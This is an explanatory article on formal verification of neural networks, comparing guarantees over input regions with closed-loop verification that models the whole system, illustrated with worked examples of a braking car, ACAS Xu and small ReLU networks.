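# Whether formal verification of neural networks needs a model of the whole system or can rely on guarantees over input regions

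## What is proved when a neural network is verified

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, whereas testing can check only some of them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to work on networks that control autonomous systems, which was followed by work on image classifiers. Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, have had an annual competition since 2020. A successful run produces something close to a theorem about the network. Researchers disagree about how much such a theorem helps someone decide whether an aircraft or a car is safe, because the network is only one part of the machine.

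### From test cases to a theorem

For the purposes of proof, a trained network is a function f that takes a list of m numbers and returns a list of n numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero:

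$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. The network's function f is therefore as precisely defined as a polynomial, though its formula is much longer.

Running f on a test input establishes its value only at that input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, faced this problem with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's prototype used 45 small networks to turn five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) into advice on turning. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If spread evenly over five dimensions, 1.5 million points would give about 17 values per measurement, leaving gaps of about 3,800 feet over a distance range of 60,760 feet. Each encounter passes through many inputs, so the real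 coverage was better, but not by much, because even a thousand times as many points would shrink the gaps only by a factor of four.

Testing can still serve as proof if a program rounds the inputs to a finite grid before they reach the network, because an engineer can then run the network on every grid point. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that this works only while the number of grid points stays small, as it often does for controllers. Photographs have far too many grid points for this method.

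Verifying a neural network usually means proving something about infinitely many inputs at once. Take a network with one input x and two hidden nodes that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its output always equals its input, which algebra can prove but no number of tests can. If x ≥ 0, the expression is x − 0 = x, and if x < 0, it is 0 − (−x) = x. Real networks have hundreds of such nodes or far more, and n nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so much of the work of building a verifier is finding ways to avoid checking every case.

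### The verification problem, and two meanings of "local"

The precise statement that somebody wants to prove is the specification. For networks it usually has the same shape. A precondition P picks out a set of inputs, a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to decide whether

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

A single input x that satisfies the precondition P while the network's output f(x) violates the postcondition Q is a counterexample, and it disproves the property. The annual competition still uses this form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe each task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) as a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. When P describes a bounded set of inputs, a successful proof is a guarantee over that region.

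The case that researchers have studied most is local robustness. It grew out of the discovery that tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can change a classifier's answer. For one given input x and a small number ε, the requirement is

$$\forall x':\ \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

The double bars denote distance. With the common choice p = ∞, the left side allows every pixel to change at once, by up to ε in any direction, and the right side requires the top-scoring class to stay the same. A proof that this holds for a given x is called a certificate, and ε is its radius.

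Test scores can be a very poor guide to local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on images of handwritten digits, varying only the random seed. All ten scored about 99.4 per cent on test images. At a radius of 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54 of 100 test images per network, with a standard deviation of 29 across the networks. Some of that spread may come from the verifier, which had a limit of five minutes per image and could have run out of time on images that were robust.

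Nothing in the general formula requires P to be small, or to have a data point at its centre. Imagine a car that brakes for an obstacle. Its network reads the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and outputs a deceleration. For the whole range in which the emergency brake is meant to work, an engineer might require

$$0 \le d \le 50,\ \ 10 \le v \le 30 \ \Rightarrow\ f(d, v) \ge 4$$

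that is, braking of at least 4 metres per second squared. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, have a rule of just this kind for a car that steers against a crosswind. The network reads the current and the previous measurement of the car's position, x₀ and x₁. For all measurements between −3.25 and 3.25, its output must satisfy |f(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

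People use "local" both for guarantees over a tiny ball around one data point and for guarantees over any bounded region of inputs, however large. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these two senses. Katz and colleagues tried both kinds of guarantee on the ACAS Xu networks. Their robustness checks covered balls around five arbitrary points. One of their other properties covered an intruder straight ahead and closing, at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying fast. Another required that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation was large, at any distance up to 60,760 feet and at any angle and speed in the design range. The head-on region has about one forty-millionth of the volume of this wider region. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which that property applied, but ran out of time on the wider one.

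The complaint that region guarantees cover only inputs near known data applies to local robustness but not to the braking rule. However wide P is, though, the guarantee covers only a single pass through the network, because the formula contains f once. It does not cover what the car does afterwards.

### What a verdict is worth

A verifier reports that a property holds, that it fails, or that the answer is unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

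Suppose the car's network commands only 3.9 at a distance of 31 metres and a speed of 12, and at least 4 everywhere else in the region. A verifier that reports the braking rule as proved is unsound, because the rule fails at that point. Now suppose the weakest braking anywhere in the region is 4.2, so the rule holds. A verifier that uses approximate bounds may show only that the output is at least 3.7. If it then returns "unknown", it is sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, attributes this outcome to over-approximation, where the computed bounds enclose the true values but are too loose to prove a property that holds. A verifier that is both sound and complete would, given enough time, either prove the rule or produce a real counterexample.

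Even a sound and complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues ran one on 20 images from a Boeing object classifier, allowing two hours per image. At a radius of 0.0001, it proved all 20 robust. At 0.01, it found counterexamples for ten and timed out on the other ten.

Soundness is the more important of the two properties for anyone who relies on the result, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict scores 10 points, "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

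### The parts that a region guarantee leaves out

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs to the formal verification of ordinary hardware and software: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier decides whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it doesn't, the verifier typically also produces a trace showing how the failure happens.

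For the braking car, S would contain the sensors, the software, the network and the brakes. E would contain the road surface and the obstacle, including whatever the obstacle does next. Φ would be the requirement that the car never touches the obstacle. A region guarantee keeps only the network from S, replaces Φ with a rule about the network's output, and leaves out E. The environment is represented only by P, the engineer's description of which inputs to expect.

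Control engineers call the physical process that a controller acts on the plant. Here it is the car in motion, with its brakes and tyres and the shrinking gap in front of it. Open-loop verification checks the network without the plant, one pass from input to output. Closed-loop verification checks the two together as each acts on the other over time. If the network runs every δ seconds, the simplest model of the loop is

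$$d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\,\delta, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - f(d_t, v_t)\,\delta$$

The output of f at one step changes its input at the next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system with this feedback as safe if every trajectory from every permitted starting state reaches a goal (for the car, v = 0) and does not enter an unsafe state (d ≤ 0) at any step.

A car can hit an obstacle even when its network has been proved to satisfy the braking rule. Suppose a sound verifier has proved the rule, and the network brakes at exactly the required 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 18 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, needs 18²/(2 × 4) = 40.5 metres to stop, so it stops in time. At 30 metres per second it needs 112.5 metres and hits the obstacle at about 22 metres per second, although the network's outputs satisfy the rule throughout. Even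 the slower car stops in time only if the network keeps braking below 10 metres per second, where the rule no longer applies and the network could release the brakes. On ice, the tyres may also deliver only 2 metres per second squared when the network commands 4.

The theorem is still true, because it was about f, and f did what the theorem says. Bak and Tran make the same point about ACAS Xu, where a property such as "turn if the intruder is straight ahead" constrains one execution of the network, whereas a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn command and on what the system advises a few seconds later. The closed-loop statement is the one a passenger would care about, but it takes more work to prove because somebody has to write equations for the plant, and the proof holds only for a plant that obeys them.

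### The question

To know that the car will not hit anything, is it enough to prove that its network gives acceptable outputs over well-chosen sets of inputs, or do people need a mathematical model of the car, its sensors and the road?

One answer defends the region guarantee as it stands because it is exact, rules out a definite class of failures, and does not depend on a model of the world that might be wrong. Seshia and colleagues would rather specify the whole system, because it is easy to say that a car must keep its distance and very hard to say what a learned component inside it should output. Daggitt and colleagues start from the system, as do Sirman, Conway and colleagues in *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated antibiotic dosing. Both groups prove that any controller obeying a certain input-output rule keeps the system safe, and leave a network verifier to check the rule. The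 most sceptical answer is that every such proof is about a mathematical model rather than the real system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett note in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that a guarantee for camera-based braking applies to the real car only as far as the model of camera and scene is faithful. Szász and colleagues show that even the network, once it runs in rounded arithmetic on hardware, can differ from the function f in the theorem.

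## The case for guarantees over input regions

A verifier needs only the network's weights, a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs to produce a region guarantee. One popular method can work without the weights. Much of the case for region guarantees is that the verifier needs so little information and, above all, no description of the world. A network with two inputs is small enough to show how such a proof works.

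### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The hidden layer comes from a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods. h₁ and h₂ can be read as the scores of two classes, with the network answering "class 1" whenever y is above 0. At the input (1, 0.5), the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and y is 1. The task is to prove that y stays above 0 when each input changes by up to ε.

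Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6], so their sum lies in [1.3, 1.7] and their difference in [0.3, 0.7]. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so h₁ and h₂ have the same ranges. The smallest y that the ranges allow is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the largest is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since y is always positive, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

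With ε = 0.3, the same steps put h₁ in [0.9, 2.1], h₂ in [0, 1.1] and y in [−0.2, 2.1]. The range for y includes negative numbers, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The −0.2 comes from subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁. But h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 1.3, and no input has both values. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval propagation returns [−1, 1], because intervals don't record how one value depends on another.

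A verifier can complete the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ is active, meaning the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. Then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.4, 1.6]. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.9, 2.1]. Every input falls into one of these cases and y is positive in both, so the property holds. The split works because the network is linear within each case, which allows x₁ to cancel in the first.

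Each further split can double the work, so verifiers usually try something cheaper first. Linear relaxation encloses a ReLU between straight lines, which keeps the bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. A ReLU whose input z cannot change sign within the region needs no approximation. Only an unstable one does, whose input can run from a negative number l to a positive number u. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual enclosure, in which the verifier may choose any α between 0 and 1:

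$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

In the example with ε = 0.3, h₁ is stable, and h₂ has l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. The upper line gives h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1), and therefore

$$y \ \ge\ (x_1+x_2) - \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) \ =\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. Linear relaxation thus proves the property without a split. At ε = 0.45 it fails too, and only the split succeeds:

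| Lower bound on y | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.1 |
| Splitting on h₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The bottom row also gives the true minimum of y. At ε = 0.5 the property itself becomes false, because the input (1, 0) gives two equal scores and y = 0.

Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps a list of unresolved cases, starting with the whole problem. It takes a case, searches for a counterexample and computes a lower bound. If the bound is positive, the case is resolved. Otherwise the verifier splits the case in two, typically on an unstable ReLU, and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the property.

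In the worst case, a verifier has to split on every ReLU. Each collision-avoidance network that Reluplex checked has 300 ReLUs, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Most instances are much easier, because a good bound settles a case before the verifier has split on every ReLU. Reluplex also delays splitting. It solves the network's linear equations while temporarily letting some ReLUs hold wrong values, repairs those values one by one, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail.

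Even so, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search trees in practice as massive. This is why even complete verifiers can run out of time. Tree search is still the best available method for exact answers. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), bound-propagation tools have won every recent edition of the annual verification competition.

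### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing reaches a region guarantee by a different route, without looking inside the network. It starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify x, g adds random noise to x many times over and returns the class that f gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class with probability p_A under this noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same answer everywhere within a distance

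$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of x. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is a worst-case argument about f. Moving x by a small step δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f's answers in the overlap stay the same. In the worst case, all the points where f gives another answer lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the step. For that f, the probability of the top class falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5). A step of length 0.3 lowers it to about 0.75, and a step of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the answer can change. For every other f with the same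 initial probabilities, the top class keeps at least this much probability. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so a program has to estimate it from samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and a further 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, then set p_B to one minus that bound. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the copies fall in the top class. With 100 copies, the lower bound is only about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. With 100,000, the bound rises to about 0.897 and the radius to 0.63, close to the 0.64 that an exact p_A of 0.9 would give. At this confidence level, up to ten in 10,000 certificates may be false on average, whereas a sound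 branch-and-bound verifier has no such error rate.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier g, and the original network f may still change its answer very close to x. A company that certifies g but installs f has no guarantee. Using g means running f many times for each input. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies, and g abstained on 12 per cent of the images because no class led clearly enough. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker can still make abstention common by moving inputs almost to the edge of the certified region.

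In exchange, the method works with any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bounds depend only on the class probability and the size of the perturbation, whatever the network's architecture. The radius is useful only if f recognises noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with added noise.

### The network as its own model

Formal verification of software usually begins with a model that approximates the system. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a lecture by Kwiatkowska (2025), describes modelling as mathematical abstraction and verification as a proof that the model meets its specification. With a trained network, a verifier can skip the abstraction, because the weights exactly define the function f that the proof is about. Interval propagation and linear relaxation do approximate f, but they never underestimate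 the range of its outputs, so a safety property proved with them also holds for f. The verifier also computes the size of the approximation error.

The argument is most useful when nobody understands the network. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people cannot reason by hand about large networks, because the networks' structure makes them incomprehensible. People can use Reluplex without knowing what a hidden node represents or having a theory of how the network will generalise from its training data. Some earlier verifiers had considered only regions so small that every ReLU stayed active or stayed inactive throughout. In the two-input example, that restriction would have stopped the analysis at ε = 0.25, where h₂ becomes unstable. Katz and colleagues instead handled the network "as a whole, without making any simplifying assumptions".

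Albarghouthi argues that "neural networks are programs", so decades of work on proving properties of programs should carry over to them. Cohen and colleagues assume even less about the network, since their theorem holds for any function f. They consider this crucial because it is unclear which assumptions about good behaviour, if any, modern architectures satisfy. They also think it is infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about where a large network's decision boundaries lie. Smoothing avoids the problem by measuring how often f gives each answer when random noise is added to the input.

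This supports only the narrow claim that the theorem is about the network itself, not an approximate model of it. The claim is about f in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding errors that Szász and colleagues studied. It also covers nothing beyond the network's output, whereas a bridge engineer's equations describe the load and the wind, if only approximately.

### Attacks that nobody has found yet

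The strongest practical argument for region guarantees comes from security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues recount the history in their position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025). Researchers found that they could fool classifiers by altering an image in a single calculated step. Others responded by training networks on such altered images, and attackers moved to methods with several steps. Defensive distillation countered those methods until attackers broke it too. Designers built each defence against the attacks they knew about. As Cohen and colleagues put it, a failed attack on such a network shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

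A proof over a region covers every input in that region, whether an altered image came from a known attack, an attack not yet invented, or dirt on a lens. In the two-input example with ε = 0.3, even an attacker with unlimited computing power and a full copy of the weights cannot find an input in the square that pushes y to 0, because none exists.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker could change a classifier's answer by changing up to five pixels of an image to any brightness. An image of 28 by 28 pixels contains about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. The verifier bounds the effect of changing many of these sets at once, and splits a group of sets only when the bound is too weak. On fully connected networks, it verified 87.2 per cent of the candidate cases, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best earlier tool. On convolutional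 networks, the type usually used for images, it verified 85.9 per cent.

Cullen and colleagues accept the theorem that a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks, and they see its appeal, but they deny that this makes a system secure. A slight rotation of an image, for instance, usually moves it outside the certified ball. A certificate also cannot show whether somebody altered the input before it reached the network, and a wrong answer can be certified too. They write that certificates, if used carelessly, may provide "more security theater than actual security".

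### Properties that need no description of the world

Albarghouthi points out that people train neural networks for tasks such as recognizing cats or translating English to Hindi because nobody can define a correct answer mathematically. Proving that such a network is always right is therefore unrealistic. Robustness can be checked without defining a cat, because it only involves comparing the network's answers with one another. Albarghouthi attributes its popularity among researchers to this generic character. Some consistency errors can also be found without a model of the room. For example, a network has made a mistake if it reports that object A is on top of B, B is on top of C, and C is on top of A.

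Liu, Chen and colleagues take this position most explicitly in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). They present their method as having the advantages of needing no knowledge of the classification task and not being specific to any attack. They contrast it with schemes that check each output against a safety rule, which work for a speed or a steering angle but not for an image label, because nobody can write such a rule for labels.

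The regions still have to be chosen, and *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) derives them from data. It groups known inputs by similarity and keeps splitting any group that contains more than one label until every group has a single label. Each group then defines a region with a centre and a radius, and Reluplex checks whether the network could give any input in that region a wrong label. This replaces the vague requirement that the network be robust with many small proofs that can run in parallel. The method also allows weaker but useful guarantees. For a network that classifies traffic lights, it might prove that no image in a region of green lights is classified as red, even if some are classified as yellow.

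The proofs in *DeepSafe* cover every point in a region, but the assumption that all those points should have the same label comes from the examples. Gopinath and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail near a region's edge, where data are sparse. Choosing P therefore still involves an assumption about the environment, in the form of a guess about which inputs should share a label. A property that requires no knowledge of the task is also weak, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

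### Certificates at run time

A certificate computed in the lab covers a small ball around a test image, and most images the network receives in use will fall outside all such balls. Several researchers have proposed computing a new guarantee for each input as it arrives.

Liu and colleagues propose computing the radius around an input within which the network's answer is stable, and rejecting the input if the radius is small. They found that correctly classified inputs tend to have much larger radii than misclassified ones, including those altered by an attacker. To find the radius, their program picks a value, uses a verifier to check whether the network is robust at that distance, and moves up or down accordingly. With a complete verifier, each check took 11 seconds on average, even for a network of about 100 neurons. An incomplete verifier took under a second and still found radii between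 44 and 100 per cent of the exact ones, apart from a few that it put at zero. For a larger network that classified handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75 per cent of the ordinary misclassified images and between 95 and 100 per cent of the altered ones, but also rejected 3 per cent of the correctly classified images.

The radius in this scheme is mathematically proven, but using it as an alarm relies on a statistical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. For a network that classified small colour photographs with only 74 per cent accuracy, Liu and colleagues could barely distinguish correctly classified inputs by radius from those altered by one of the three attacks they tried. An attacker who knows about the threshold might also look for altered inputs with large radii.

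Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, moved nearly all the work to before deployment. Their program first computes a Lipschitz bound L, a limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input moves. The bound is a product of one number per layer, each of which limits how much that layer can stretch a distance. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it adds nothing. When an input arrives, the program only has to check that

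$$\text{gap between the top score and each other score} \ >\ \varepsilon L$$

In the two-input example, the hidden layer stretches distances by at most √2, and taking the difference of the scores contributes another factor of √2, so L = 2. At (1, 0.5) the gap is 1. No change shorter than 0.5 can close it, and the input (1, 0), exactly 0.5 away, closes it, so the bound is exact on this small network. Cohen and colleagues found bounds of this type very loose on large, expressive networks, and a loose bound makes the program fail to certify regions where the guarantee holds.

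The checking program can itself be wrong. Tobler and colleagues made an earlier certifier of this type fail. They took a digit classifier with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then certified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images as correctly and robustly classified at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of them, Tobler and colleagues found altered images within that radius that changed the classifier's answer. Their own certifier has a machine-checked proof of its code and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, but they say some rounding issues remain.

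Sampling makes smoothing harder to use at run time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the number of samples as a main limitation. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the sampling with a second network that predicts the class probabilities. A single calibration step turns these predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

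A system that rejects an input still has to do something. A photo library can ask its user for help, but a car at speed needs a fallback whose safety depends on the car and the road.

### A contract for one component

The verification formula, "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q", also works as a contract between the people who train a network and those who build the machine around it. The builders agree to supply only inputs that satisfy P, and the trainers guarantee that the outputs will then satisfy Q. A verifier can check the trainers' guarantee without access to the machine. If the trainers retrain the network, they can rerun that check without anyone having to repeat the analysis of the rest of the machine.

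The input region P can be as large as the task requires, provided the verifier can handle it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define certification using pairs of input regions and output properties. In their example, a four-layer network's first score must never fall below its second when both inputs are between −1 and 1. Bound propagation shows that the first score lies in [0, 7] and the second in [−17.4, 0], so the property holds for every input in that square.

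Verification methods can also work backwards, from an acceptable output to the inputs that guarantee it. In the two-input network, y is above 0 exactly when x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both positive. The trainers could give the builders these two inequalities as the conditions under which the component works. Finding the exact set of inputs is infeasible for large networks, but a verifier can compute a smaller set that is certain to lie inside it. The verifier can then calculate what share of P this smaller set covers, which is useful even when the full property fails.

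Contracts like this have long been used to verify ordinary programs. Albarghouthi traces the practice to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program computes factorials. Turing proved a small result about each instruction and combined these into a proof about the whole program. A region guarantee can likewise be one lemma in a longer proof. The other lemmas need separate proofs, including the lemma that Q is enough to keep the machine safe.

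The people who develop these methods generally ask for no more than that. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe certification as one set of tools within a safety assurance process that also needs regulation and clear accountability. Because certification is resource-intensive, they recommend it mainly for safety-critical and security-critical uses. In the 2025 lecture, Kwiatkowska called robustness certification a "crucial part of safety assurance" before deployment, and concluded that the field needs integrated processes for validation and assurance, "not just (probabilistic) verification".

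## The case for a model of the whole system

Whether a rule about a network's output keeps a car safe depends on the car. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its network detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The network commands full braking and keeps commanding it until the car stops. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25\ \text{m}$$

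and the car stops with half the gap to spare. On a wet road with worn tyres, full braking might deliver only 3 metres per second squared. The car then needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, and it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second.

The network is the same function f on both roads, so anything a verifier proves about f holds on both. If facts about f alone could guarantee safety, they would guarantee it on the wet road too, where the car crashes. No verifier, however fast or precise, can therefore prove this car safe from the network's weights alone. The same argument applies to sensors. If a faulty sensor reports 50 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car crashes at about 9 metres per second even on the dry road, with the network and the brakes both working as designed.

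The argument implies that a safety proof needs at least one premise about the plant, but not that the premise must be elaborate. In this example a single inequality is enough, because the car stops within 50 metres if it decelerates at 4 metres per second squared or more. Engineers could check the deceleration on a test track without writing equations for the tyres.

The argument also leaves open where the premise about the car's braking should go. An engineer who knows that full braking always decelerates the car by at least 4 m/s² can calculate that it needs at most v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. The network's specification could then require full braking whenever the distance is below v²/8 plus the distance covered in one control step. A verifier could check that the network follows this rule without a model of the car, because the engineer has written the fact about braking into the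 precondition. The braking example therefore refutes the claim that facts about the network alone are sufficient, but it is compatible with using region guarantees as contracts.

### Specifying the whole instead of the part

Seshia and colleagues favour a system model for a different reason, which is that specifications for learned components are hard to write. They give the example of a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image, another task that nobody can define exactly. They believe that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should instead specify the behaviour of the entire system, or of a part large enough to specify precisely. For example, engineers can state the property "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" without mentioning machine learning. For testing the component itself, they would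 accept a "likely specification", which a program infers from examples of the component's behaviour.

A rule for a component can also accept unsafe networks and reject safe ones. A network that obeys the earlier braking rule, which required at least 4 metres per second squared throughout its range, can still crash at 30 metres per second. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second, 50 metres from the obstacle, needs only 1 metre per second squared to stop in time, so a network that brakes gently there violates the rule without endangering anyone. An end-to-end property classifies both networks correctly. It also allows a vision module to mistake a lorry for a bus, as long as the car brakes for both.

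This argument is much stronger for perception than for control. A deceleration or steering angle has a clear physical meaning, so engineers can write sensible rules about it, even if the rules are sometimes too strict.

Verifying an end-to-end property requires a model of the environment, which Seshia and colleagues acknowledge is hard to build. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they write, "it may be impossible even to precisely define all the variables", let alone all the possible behaviours. Engineers who verify computer chips deal with unknowns in the environment by letting it do anything within loose limits. In traffic, this produces so many false alarms that the result is useless. If any nearby driver may swerve at any moment, the model contains a crash that no car could avoid, so the verifier rejects every design. Models of human drivers learned from data are less pessimistic, but their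 accuracy is limited by the quality of the data.

In end-to-end specification, the property is therefore easy to write, but the environment is hard to describe. Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for a limited set of assumptions about the environment that together guarantee the property and that the system can monitor as it runs. For the braking car, one assumption might be that the road has enough grip for the car to decelerate at 4 metres per second squared. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds and the car needs a fallback. By 2017 they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

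In a later, more moderate version of the argument, the same three researchers partly restored the component specification they had called unnecessary. They still write the system-level property first, but then derive from it constraints on the learned component's inputs and outputs, and use these as the component's specification. This gives region guarantees a definite role. They recommend modeling the environment with probabilities where the data support them and worst-case assumptions elsewhere.

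### Following every trajectory at once

With a model of the plant, a verifier can track the network and the plant together over time, usually by closed-loop reachability. The verifier starts from a set of states, bounds the commands the network could give in any of them, uses the plant's equations to compute the next set of states, and repeats. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes this procedure for plants that move continuously. The verifier bounds the network's command at the start of each control interval and holds the command constant while computing the plant's motion up to the next interval.

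The braking car can serve as an example. Let the network output a braking level b between 0 and 1, and let the dry-road car slow by 8b metres per second squared. The network runs every half second, so

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.5\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.5 \times 8b_t$$

with the speed set to zero once the car has stopped. The car starts somewhere between 50 and 52 metres from the obstacle, at 19 to 20 metres per second. Suppose that at every step the verifier proves that b lies between 0.9 and 1 for all distances and speeds in the current box, so the speed falls by 3.6 to 4 metres per second. The smallest possible distance after the first step is 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 metres, and the largest is 52 − 0.5 × 19 = 42.5. The later boxes follow in the same way:

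| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 52 | 19 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 to 42.5 | 15 to 16.4 |
| 1.0 | 31.8 to 35 | 11 to 12.8 |
| 1.5 | 25.4 to 29.5 | 7 to 9.2 |
| 2.0 | 20.8 to 26 | 3 to 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 18 to 24.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 3.0 | 17 to 24.5 | 0 |

Every car that starts in the first box has stopped after three seconds, at least 17 metres short of the obstacle. On the wet road, the 8 in the equation becomes a 3. With the same bounds on the network's output, the box first extends past the obstacle after 3.5 seconds, and after 4 seconds the whole box lies beyond it, which proves that every car crashes.

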